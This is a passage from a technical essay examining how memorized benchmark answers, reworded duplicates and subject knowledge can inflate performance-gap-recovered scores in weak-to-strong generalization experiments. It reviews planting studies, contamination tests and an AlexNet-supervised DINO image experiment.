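Storage can also be measured without having the model answer questions. Wei and colleagues checked whether a model gave the text of planted MMLU questions a higher probability than the text of unplanted ones. The table shows how often this was true for a randomly chosen pair, one planted and one unplanted. A model that had stored nothing would score about 0.5. Both models trained on the same 500 billion tokens, with the same planted items.

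| Copies | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If the smaller model supervised the larger one, the difference in memory would be greatest at 16 or 64 copies, even though both models were trained on exactly the same text. The supervisors and students in the 2023 experiments also shared the same training text. But the table measures familiarity with a question's text, and a model can be familiar with that text without being able to answer the question.

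The yes/no format of those experiments adds a step to using a stored answer. A leaked copy of the SciQ freezing question contains the question and the answer "exothermic", but it doesn't contain the label "correct" or pair the question with "endothermic" and the label "incorrect". The student has no label to recall, so it has to detect whether the candidate matches the stored answer and then learn which of its two outputs stands for a match.

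As in the one-weight model, finetuning on weak labels can teach the student which output to use. It is less certain that the student can match a candidate to the answer it memorized. In the HellaSwag and PIQA tests, the researchers' software compared the options and picked the most probable one. A student classifier receives one candidate at a time and must classify it from its own activations. If the student has memorized the sentence with "exothermic", it should give "endothermic" a low probability in that sentence, and the activations may reflect this.

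Accuracies from planting experiments could overestimate recall in a yes/no test, because a change of format can make stored answers useless, as the WinoGrande results show. They could also underestimate it, because Wei and colleagues tested their models without finetuning them on the task, and finetuning might make stored answers easier to use.

### Repetition and forgetting

How much planted text a model remembers at the end of pretraining depends on when the copies appear as well as how many there are. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, each with the planted text limited to one part of training. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model did not retain it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than one trained on the same copies spread throughout training. A researcher who counts the copies of a question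 in a student's pretraining data would also need to know when in training they appeared.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put numbers on the effect of repetition. They planted questions and answers from seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA, in the pretraining data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They held back 10,000 questions and repeated the others 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point over the held-back questions, and 144 copies raised it by 19. (The same training run contained nine unrelated experiments. The researchers tested for interference between them and found no sign of it.)

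These gains are much smaller than those in the earlier planting experiment by Bordt and colleagues, where four copies raised a model of similar size from 52.1% to 67.6%. Bordt and Pawelczyk point to forgetting as the reason. Their model was trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times what a common rule recommends for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget, so training continued on plenty of other text after each copy.

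Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted a separate group of questions early on and left them out of the rest of training. Much of the benefit disappeared, though the effect of 144 copies was still detectable at the end. Strangely, the effect of four copies was also detectable, but the effects of the numbers in between were not. They suspect that the groups of questions differed in some systematic way. A measured gain of 1 point is therefore weak evidence that exposure had an effect.

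Planted answers can also raise scores on a related benchmark. In a short additional training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced about 1% of the data with answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set rose by 6.2 points. The planted answers were far more concentrated than in the Hubble models' training data, which may explain why unseen items improved in this experiment but mostly did not in Hubble. Bordt and Pawelczyk think the two benchmarks contain similar questions, in which case some items that seemed uncontaminated were partly exposed.

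### Written solutions and sampling

A model needs many more copies of an item to write out a memorized solution than to choose between options. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (cited earlier as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models up to 10 copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100.

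The models had stored something well before that jump, because their predictions of the reference solutions improved long before they could produce the right answers. After a single copy, most predicted the solutions better than the researchers estimated an uncontaminated model could with any amount of computing power. The exact limit is doubtful because the researchers extrapolated it from small models.

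Reciting a solution is difficult because one wrong word can derail it. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it completes a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Real models often become more certain as they get further into a memorized text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, as:

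loss(t) ≈ E + A·t^(−α)

Here E is the uncertainty that never goes away, A sets the size of the uncertainty that does, and α is the rate at which it fades. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reciting a whole solution of length T:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

If E is above zero, this chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, it shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is above 1, the model becomes certain so quickly that the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length.

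Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with up to 10 copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions. In a weak-to-strong experiment with written answers, an unusually steep fall at higher temperatures would be a reason to suspect recall. This check would not apply to the classifiers in the 2023 language experiments, because they produce no text.

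When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04%, no matter how many copies of the originals the model had trained on. The high scores on the original problems therefore came from recall. Models trained without the problems could not solve them, so the experiment can't show how recall combines with mathematical skill.

Finetuning made heavily contaminated models forget the test solutions, but it made models with fewer than 10 copies better at predicting them. At 10 copies, it made no difference. The experiment doesn't show what finetuning on wrong labels would do.

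### An estimate from measured recall

The earlier example of a student that learned nothing assumed perfect recall, which we can replace with figures from Bordt and Pawelczyk. Their model got 55.15% of the held-back questions right and, with the 19-point gain, about 74% of the questions it had read 144 times. As before, 20% of the test items are exposed, and the ceiling from true labels is 20 points above the supervisor on clean items.

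| | Clean items | Exposed items | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 55% | 55% | 55.0% |
| Strong student | 55% | 74% | 58.8% |
| Strong ceiling | 75% | 94% | 78.8% |

Putting these accuracies into the PGR decomposition gives 3.8/23.8, or 0.16, although clean PGR is 0. With perfect recall, the same calculation gave 0.33. If the student had read each exposed item only four times, the gain would be 1 point and PGR would be about 0.01.

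The estimate of 0.16 depends on several assumptions:

- The 19-point gain survives finetuning on weak labels and on true labels. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured it without either.
- The gain is the same on yes/no items as on the original multiple-choice questions, and an average over seven benchmarks applies to the dataset in use.
- The ceiling gains as much from recall as the student does, even though it could already answer more of the questions.
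- The supervisor gains nothing from exposure. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effect of contamination grew with model size, so a smaller supervisor would probably gain less than the student, but it might still gain something. If it gained half as much, PGR would be 0.09.
- Every exposed item appeared 144 times, spread throughout pretraining.

The result also depends on how much true labels help. If they put the ceiling only 5 points above the supervisor on clean items, the same student has a PGR of 0.43 after 144 copies and 0.04 after four.

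## Reworded questions and subject knowledge: what counts as inflation

Planted answers show how an exact copy of a test question can help a model. A student model may instead have trained on a paraphrase of the question, a statement of the fact behind it, or a whole chapter on the subject. Whether this inflates PGR depends on what the student learned from the text and what PGR is supposed to measure.

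A question about rain can illustrate the whole range. It comes from *QuaRTz* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), one of the 22 language datasets that OpenAI used in its 2023 experiments. The researchers picked 400 general statements, such as "More rain causes damper surfaces," and crowd workers wrote 3,864 questions about them. One asks whether more rain causes wetter or drier land.

### Searching for reworded copies

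Spiesberger searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for reworded test items. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the finetuning data, about 260 gigabytes. A language model converted each passage and each test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each programming problem, Spiesberger took the 0.1% of passages with the closest embeddings, and another model judged 100 of them from each of five training datasets.

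A passage counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test item. This definition covers paraphrases and more general problems that include the test item as a special case. The search found duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 75.9% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

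Spiesberger considers these figures lower bounds, since the search left out most of the pretraining text and the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces passages that posed a more general problem. But the judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a hand-labeled sample. At that rate, it would flag five or six of every 100 unrelated passages as duplicates, enough to make almost any problem look contaminated. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs to remove such errors, so the reported coverage depends on how well that recheck worked.

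Spiesberger also ran several standard filters on the duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

### Finetuning on duplicates

To measure the effect of such passages, Spiesberger split each of three benchmarks in half, finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both. The benchmarks were MuSR (only the murder mysteries), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MBPP (short programming tasks). Some models trained on exact duplicates, others on newly written semantic duplicates, and a third group on near neighbors, which were passages from Olmo's training data that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates.

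The table gives accuracy in percent. Ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates or choosing the neighbors.

| Finetuning data | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | ZebraLogic, seen half | ZebraLogic, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 36.9 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
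| Near neighbors | – | 65.3–68.6 | – | 22.9 | – | 48.8 |

Exact duplicates of MBPP raised scores by about 17 points on seen items and only 2 on unseen ones, as we would expect from recall. On MuSR, scores rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. Recall of particular answers can't explain the gain on the unseen half, so the model must have learned something about how to solve these mysteries.

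Spiesberger calls such a gain "shallow generalization" if it reaches new items from the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed at about 28%. That is weak evidence that the skill was narrow, because guessing would give about 24% and the model may have been too poor at the test to show any improvement. But semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had apparently become better at programming more generally.

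The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because many of the "unseen" items were not new to the model. Olmo 3's earlier training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test. The duplicates on all three benchmarks also came with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and on MuSR the gains were larger with a better teacher. Some of the improvement may come from imitating good reasoning, which a leaked question and answer would not provide.

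In another experiment, Spiesberger tried to match the amount of duplication in real training data. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 passages overall. The experiment therefore used 10,000 finetuning examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on unseen MuSR items than the same models finetuned without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model without duplicates got worse during training. The duplication rate also came from MBPP rather than MuSR, because the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR items.

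Shallow generalization is a problem for clean PGR, which is valid only if exposure to some test items doesn't help with the others. Suppose duplicates in the pretraining data add 10 points to the student's and the ceiling's accuracy on every item, exposed or clean, and nothing to the supervisor's. Without that boost, the supervisor and student would both score 60% and the ceiling 80%. With it, the student scores 70% and the ceiling 90%, so PGR is 10/30, or 0.33, on both exposed and clean items, even though the student learned nothing from the weak labels. Comparing the two PGRs would not reveal the contamination.

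The boost would probably be smaller in a real weak-to-strong experiment, because the supervisor trains on true labels from the same benchmark. It can learn the test's patterns from those labels, even if it didn't learn them in pretraining.

### Practice without the test items

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without training it on the questions or paraphrases of them, for example by adding question-and-answer material to pretraining or by choosing data according to how it affects benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models difficult to compare.

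The researchers tested 56 base models. For the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 math problems before testing it on GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

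The newer models' lead over older ones depended on the format of the questions. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a model normally answers by assigning a probability to each completion, and newer and older models did about equally well this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Practice on multiple-choice questions reduced these leads to about 1 point. On MMLU, the newer models lost most of their lead when the options were not listed.

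Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models had practiced multiple-choice questions and had probably not memorized MMLU. The better evidence for this is that older models caught up after training on questions from other benchmarks, which should not have taught them MMLU's answers. The effect of changing the question format is not decisive, because a new format can also make a memorized answer useless, as it did for the Hubble models.

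After all the models had practiced, those with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and the relationship between compute and accuracy became more regular. Newer models still improved on the best earlier ones at a given amount of compute, but the improvement was only about a sixth of what it had seemed.

Weak-to-strong experiments already include something like this adjustment, because the supervisor, student and ceiling are all finetuned on the same task. Differences in earlier practice should therefore distort PGR less than they distort comparisons between base models that have not been finetuned. But the student trains on flawed labels, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test whether such training removes the differences. This uncertainty matters most when the models come from different developers. In EleutherAI's experiment, the supervisor belonged to the Qwen 1.5 family,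 whose pretraining included instructions and responses, so it may have started with more practice than is usual for a supervisor of its size.

### Tests that separate recall from knowledge

If researchers can't inspect the pretraining data, they can change a question and see how the student responds. The table below shows how two students would answer versions of the rain question. One has memorized the original wording and its answer, and the other understands how rain affects land.

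| Change | Version of the rain question | Student that memorized the question | Student that understands rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Does heavier rainfall make the ground wetter or drier? | May not recognize the question and has to guess | Wetter |
| Reversed fact | Does less rain cause wetter land or drier land? | Wetter, if it recognizes the question | Drier |
| Reordered options | A is now "drier land" and B is "wetter land" | Wrong if it memorized only the letter A | Wetter |
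| Hidden option | "Drier land" is blank, and the student has to restore it | Restores the exact words | Has to guess the words |
| New question on the same fact | Two fields are alike, but one gets more rain. Which one needs less watering? | Has no stored answer | The field that gets more rain |

Reversing the fact is the most revealing of these changes because it makes the memorized answer wrong. Suppose a student answers a share m of the items from memory, always correctly, and gets a share k of the others right from knowledge. Its accuracy on the original test is m + (1 − m)k. If it still gives its memorized answers after the reversal, this falls to (1 − m)k. The drop is m, so a student whose accuracy falls from 80% to 65% answered 15% of the items from memory.

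Rewording would affect the same student much less. If it no longer recognizes the memorized items, it can still answer them from knowledge, with an accuracy of about 76%. It would therefore lose only 3.5 points, even though it has memorized just as many items. So a student can recall many answers and still show only a small drop after rewording. A student that read a paraphrase may also recognize the new wording and lose nothing.

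#### When the fact is reversed

A model can fail on reversed questions without having memorized the originals. Tafjord and colleagues had crowd workers write a reversed version of each QuaRTz question, and tested a BERT model finetuned on general science questions. It got 76.0% of the original questions right but only 33.2% of the reversed ones. By the formula, it would have answered 43% of the items from memory, which is impossible because the questions were new. The model probably relied on associations, such as the one between "rain" and "wetter", and ignored the word "less".

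Training can also create or remove this weakness. When Tafjord and colleagues trained models only on the original questions, the models did worse than chance on reversed ones. Models trained on equal numbers of original and reversed questions did about equally well on each kind. Failure after a reversal therefore shows that a student didn't follow the changed fact, but this alone doesn't show that the student had memorized the item.

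The reversal test can also fail to detect recall. QuaRTz is public and includes the reversed questions, so a student that memorized the entire dataset would answer from memory that less rain causes drier land. Researchers would need unpublished reversals. They could also check beforehand that the two versions are equally difficult for a model that has seen neither.

#### When the wording changes

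In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six language models on 100 MMLU questions and on reworded versions of them. They had GPT-4o, one of the six, paraphrase each question and write another version that described its main subjects indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost the most, between 13 and 15 points on each kind of rewording.

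These drops could come from recall, but indirect questions are also harder to understand, and a paraphrase can change a question's meaning by mistake. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases it had written, which suggests that some of them were clearer or easier than the originals. The published averages are also inconsistent. The indirect versions lowered accuracy by 7.0 points according to the table of results by model, but by 11.5 points according to the table by subject.

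#### When the options move or disappear

Reordering the options can cause a false alarm if a model prefers a particular position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models are strongly biased towards option A. If "wetter land" moves from A to B, such a model may switch to a wrong answer without ever having memorized the question. Because small models are the supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments, reordering could change PGR by lowering the supervisor's score. (It doesn't apply to the yes/no items in the 2023 experiments, which show one candidate answer at a time.)

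Reddy and Karmakar also tested whether the models could restore hidden text from 513 MMLU questions. In one test, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden option's original wording. Subject knowledge doesn't require knowing how someone worded a wrong answer, so restoring it seems like good evidence of exposure. In the other, they removed a word from the question.

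On average, the models restored the hidden option word for word in 14.2% of cases and matched at least half of its words in 45.8%. They restored the missing word in 47.4% of cases. Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as contaminated if a model restored at least half of the option's words or the exact missing word, which flagged 72.5% of the questions. In a separate web search, they found 13.8% of the same questions online with nearly the original wording and the right answer.

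The 72.5% figure is probably much too high, as the rain question shows. If someone hides "drier land" and reveals that "wetter land" is correct, anyone could guess the missing option. The word "rain" would be almost as easy to guess in "More ___ causes wetter land." MMLU questions are usually harder than this, but their wrong options can be just as predictable, for example when they continue a series of numbers. Reddy and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing, but the test needs a comparison with questions the models could not have seen.

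One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, matched at least half of the hidden option in 76.6% of cases but never restored one exactly. It also restored none of the missing words in 513 attempts. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had memorized the ideas in the questions without the wording. A fault in how they collected or scored the model's answers seems more likely, because even a model that had never seen MMLU should guess a few missing words correctly from context. A scoring fault would also explain why the model scored only 29.2% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%.

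Such tests can also miss memorized items, because a model that doesn't try to complete a text may still have memorized it. *KMMMU* (2026), which describes a benchmark of Korean exam questions, reports that models given the first 35% of a question usually didn't try to continue it.

#### When the question is new

New questions on the same facts come closest to testing knowledge directly. Researchers can write them from QuaRTz, where each general statement supports about ten questions. For example, they could write another question from the statement about rain. The main danger is that the new question is harder. The question about watering fields requires another step of reasoning, so a student that has learned that rain wets the ground might still get the question wrong.

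A student can also pass this test through shallow generalization. After enough practice on QuaRTz, it might do well on any question written in the same style without understanding rain any better. Spiesberger recommends reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If the student improves on new QuaRTz questions but not on other science questions about cause and effect, it has probably learned the style of QuaRTz questions.

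To calculate PGR on altered questions, researchers would have to test the supervisor and the ceiling model as well as the student. If the alterations make the questions harder for all three models, every score falls, and the student's drop alone could easily look like a loss of recall.

### Two readings of PGR

A score is inflated if it is higher than the thing it is meant to measure would justify. Researchers use PGR to measure two different things, and whether a gain from domain knowledge counts as inflation depends on which one they are measuring.

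PGR can be read as a measure of how well weak labels draw out what the student can do on a task. On this reading, a memorized answer to the rain question inflates PGR, because the weak labels get credit for an answer that would be useless for a different question about rain. Domain knowledge doesn't inflate PGR, because the labels are supposed to draw it out. Subtracting everything the student learned in pretraining would leave little to measure. A practical advantage of this reading is that researchers can test it by writing new questions on the same facts and checking whether PGR stays the same.

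PGR can also be used to forecast how well weak supervision will work on tasks for which no human has written answers. The 2023 experiments were designed for this purpose, which is why the paper reporting them warns about pretraining leakage. People have written countless times that rain makes the ground wet, so a few weak labels may be enough to draw that knowledge out of the student. If knowledge that no human has written down is harder to draw out, PGR on questions about rain gives too high a forecast, even if the student has never seen any of the questions.

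The argument against discounting domain knowledge in this way is that nobody has shown how much it distorts the forecast. Human writing might teach a model to tell true statements from false ones in general, including statements about its own discoveries. Domain knowledge would then help in the future as well, and the forecast could be about right. Tests on questions with human-written answers can't settle this, even if researchers reword the questions carefully.

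PGR is best called inflated when it includes recalled answers, and overoptimistic when domain knowledge makes it a poor forecast. Suppose a student has a PGR of 0.67 on the original questions and 0.50 on equally difficult new questions about the same facts. The difference of 0.17 is probably inflation. The remaining 0.50 may accurately measure how well the weak labels drew out the student's knowledge of science, but may still be too high as a forecast for problems that no human has solved.

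One could object that recall and knowledge differ only in degree. The statement "More rain causes damper surfaces" answers both the rain question and its reversal. Under Spiesberger's definition, a general problem can be a duplicate of a specific one, so the definition, if applied broadly enough, would count much of a science textbook as contamination. The MuSR results are also hard to classify. If the task is to solve MuSR mysteries, the models gained a real ability, but if the task is to reason about evidence in general, much of the gain may be inflation.

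A distinction of degree can still be useful if researchers specify the task and measure PGR on questions that differ from the original test by varying amounts. They could report it for the original questions, paraphrases, reversals, new questions on the same facts, and questions on other facts. The drop may be gradual or sudden. In Spiesberger's experiments, MuSR scores stayed high on substantially rewritten stories but fell back to about their starting level on near neighbors. On ZebraLogic, paraphrasing the puzzles removed nearly all of the gain, so a single cutoff would not work for every benchmark.

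Spiesberger also considers the objection that shallow generalization may be good enough in practice. If developers can train models on examples of every common task, users may not care whether the models can handle unfamiliar ones. This is a reasonable defense of a PGR that measures performance on familiar tasks, but it doesn't support the forecast, because developers can't collect human-written solutions to problems that no human has solved.

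## AlexNet supervising DINO: a student that never saw labels

A forecast for problems that no human has solved would be more convincing if it came from student models that had never been trained on human answers to their task. Burns and colleagues ran one such experiment, with images instead of text, and presented it as a proof of concept that weak labels can draw out knowledge a model was never shown directly.

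ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on ImageNet's human labels. The students were built on networks trained with DINO, a method that uses pictures without labels. DINO trains a network to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture.

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to label ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images separate from the training set. They then trained a linear classifier on features from an unchanged DINO network, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 of the images, and tested it on the other 10,000. The strong ceiling was the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. They tried two DINO architectures, ResNet-50 and the more accurate ViT-B/8.

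| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Strong student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 4.1/7.1 = 0.58 | 7.6/18.3 = 0.42 |

ViT-B/8 gained more over AlexNet than ResNet-50 did, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size. Two networks are too few to establish the opposite trend for images, especially since Burns and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 classifier for 20 epochs and the ViT-B/8 classifier for 5. The ResNet-50 figure is also less stable, since one more percentage point of student accuracy would raise its PGR by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for ViT-B/8.

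Neither network had a stored label to recall, yet both students beat their supervisor. Positive PGR therefore doesn't require memorized labels.

### How a student can correct labels it has no memory of

The 40,000 training images include about 40 per category. If AlexNet were equally accurate on every category, it would label about 23 of those 40 correctly and scatter the other 17 among other categories. If DINO's features place all 40 images close together, a linear classifier can't easily separate the 17 mislabeled images from the rest. It does best by giving the whole group its most common label, which is the correct one, so the student labels all 40 correctly.

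This is the one-weight model again, with similarity between pictures in place of recall. With 1,000 categories, the student can learn the right name even if fewer than half the labels are correct, as long as the correct label is the most common one among similar pictures. But AlexNet's mistakes are unevenly distributed. If it gives most pictures of one breed of dog the name of a similar breed, the student will learn the wrong name.

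The explanation depends on the features grouping pictures by category before anyone supplies labels, and there is good evidence that they do. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes a successor to DINO, gives results for ViT-S/8, a smaller DINO network. One test classifies a picture by a vote among the labeled pictures with the most similar features. This method needs no further training and was right 78.6% of the time. A linear classifier trained on true labels did only slightly better, at 79.2%.

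So DINO had learned useful categories from unlabeled images, and the labels were mostly needed to name them. This resembles domain knowledge in a language model, but ImageNet is an unusually helpful source of it. People chose its pictures to illustrate the same 1,000 categories that the test uses, so DINO's training reflected some human judgment even without labels.

Labels also influenced DINO indirectly. According to *DINOv2*, researchers developed most self-supervised methods like DINO while checking their scores on ImageNet's validation set, which Burns and colleagues also used. Checking scores can't store a particular picture's label in the network, but it can lead researchers to favor methods whose features happen to suit ImageNet's categories. A researcher facing a problem that no human has solved would have no such scores to check.

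The DINOv2 figures also suggest that the ceiling in the table is low. ViT-S/8 reached 79.2% with labels for ImageNet's full training set, while the larger ViT-B/8 reached 74.9% with 40,000 labels. Using 79.2% as the ceiling lowers the ViT-B/8 student's PGR from 0.42 to 7.6/22.6, or 0.34. The original figure is the fairer comparison, since the student and ceiling trained on the same number of images. But even without contamination, a "strong ceiling" may be well below what the strong model can achieve.

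### Why the result doesn't settle the language scores

Comparing the image PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42 with the language PGRs, which were often above 0.50 for the largest students, can't show that recall added little to the language results. If clean PGR on a language task were 0.20 and memorized answers raised the measured value to 0.50, the image results would still be exactly the same.

The language and image experiments differ in several ways that affect PGR. The language items had two possible labels and the images had 1,000, so an image student that rejects a wrong label still has 999 categories to choose from. The language supervisors were smaller models from the same family as their students and shared their pretraining data. AlexNet had a different architecture from its students and learned from labels they never saw, so its mistakes may have been harder for them to copy.

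The training method also differed. Training adjusted the whole network for the language students but only a linear classifier for the image students. This difference may matter less than the others, because Burns and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on frozen language models and got results qualitatively similar to those from full finetuning.

Later work with images shows how much PGR can vary when there is nothing to recall. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures degraded in 19 ways, such as by blur or noise. The supervisor was trained on normal pictures but had to label degraded ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation.

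The most-common-label account may explain this. Suppose AlexNet is right about 30% of the blurred pictures in a category and gives another 40% the same wrong name. A student that adopts the most common label gets every picture in the category wrong, so it does worse than its supervisor. Jeon and colleagues did not test this. They emphasize that supervisors vary more in quality on unfamiliar pictures, and their remedy is to train the student on labels from several supervisors while learning how much weight to give each.

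PGR went from clearly positive on one dataset to negative on another, although the student had no stored labels in either case. A difference in PGR between datasets is therefore weak evidence of a difference in memorization. The low PGR on OpenAI's private reward-modeling data could likewise come from the supervisor's errors, even if memorization did not differ between the public and private tasks.

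There is also evidence from artificial data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended Charikar and colleagues' guarantee to cross-entropy, the usual penalty in classification. This version requires features that can express the truth and an unusual training procedure, which blends many classifiers and reverses the direction in which training normally measures the mismatch between student and labels. The student's cross-entropy against the truth is then lower than the supervisor's by at least the remaining mismatch, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of classifiers grows.

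With 100 classifiers, the improvement closely followed the mismatch on synthetic data and on real text and images. The student could not have memorized answers to the synthetic data, so this is another gain that doesn't depend on recall, although the theory is about cross-entropy rather than PGR.

### Pretraining as a good starting point

DINO was pretrained, though without labels. Yao and colleagues argue that students need pretraining to beat their supervisors, and they support this with a mathematical model and the checkpoint experiments described earlier.

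In the model, each input is a list of d random numbers, x. The correct answer is f(v\*·x), where v\* is a direction in d-dimensional space and f is a curve. The student is given f and has to learn v\*. The weak supervisor uses a different direction that is only partly aligned with v\*, so its labels are informative but contain systematic errors.

Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which data varies most, stands in for pretraining. It uses the inputs without their answers. Pretraining helps if the direction v along which the inputs vary most is close to v\*, so the unlabeled data must have structure that is relevant to the task.

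Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, that direction is almost perpendicular to v\*, with a typical correlation of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that a student starting there makes essentially no progress, even with true labels. The strong ceiling is then worse than the weak supervisor, so PGR would be meaningless.

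This failure depends on the curve f having no overall linear or quadratic trend that a student could easily pick up, and on the number of training examples growing only in proportion to d. Yao and colleagues' claim that pretraining is necessary is about large language models, and they acknowledge that other theories allow students to beat their supervisors from a random start, as the small network studied by Oh and colleagues did.

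A student that starts close enough to v\* behaves differently. If its starting correlation with v\* is at least τ, its expected squared distance from v\* after T training steps is at most

a^T × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − a^T) × D, where D = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here a is slightly below 1, so a^T shrinks during training and the bound moves from its starting value, 2 − 2τ, towards D. The size of D depends on the supervisor's bias (φ), the step size (δ), the noise in the updates (G) and how strongly the true answers pull the student towards v\* (μ). The student improves at first and then stalls, because more training on biased labels can't remove their bias. The proof covers only starts within a few degrees of v\*, but simulations suggest that the useful region extends to about 50 degrees.

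Yao and colleagues also simulated training in 200 dimensions, with a supervisor whose correlation with the truth was 0.5. Students that started at a correlation of 0.1 never surpassed the supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or 0.9 ended well above it.

The successful students were already better than their supervisor before training on any weak labels, though. The distance between two directions in this model is √(2 − 2 × correlation), which puts the supervisor at 1.00 from the truth, while a student with a correlation of 0.7 starts at 0.77. Better evidence that the labels helped comes from a different simulation, in which a student that started out worse than its supervisor ended up better, provided that the learning rate was neither too small nor too large.

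These simulated students were pretrained only on inputs, so they had no answers to recall. Like the DINO experiment, the simulations show that structure learned without labels can be enough for a student to outperform its weak supervisor.

### Learned features or stored answers

In the experiments with real language models, supervisors with about 1 billion parameters labeled 4,000 pairs of replies for students with about 7 billion. The first 15 or so checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Yao and colleagues then compared each student's accuracy with the model's ordinary evaluation loss and with the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on true labels to identify the preferred reply from the model's activations. The table shows how much of the variation in student accuracy each measure explained (R²). The probe comparison covers the first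 50 checkpoints.

| Model and task | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of four cases. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that students succeed once pretraining has made the relevant concept easy to read. The relationship is less surprising because they describe the students, like the probe, as linear classifiers on frozen models. Both use the same activations and differ mainly in whether they are trained on true or weak labels, so anything that helps one should usually help the other.

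Stored answers could produce the same correlation, because a linear classifier can use the one-weight model's recall feature as easily as a feature based on understanding. If a model is trained on more answer keys as pretraining continues, both the probe and the student should improve. A model's first checkpoint has neither useful features nor stored answers, so we can't tell which absence made it fail as a student.

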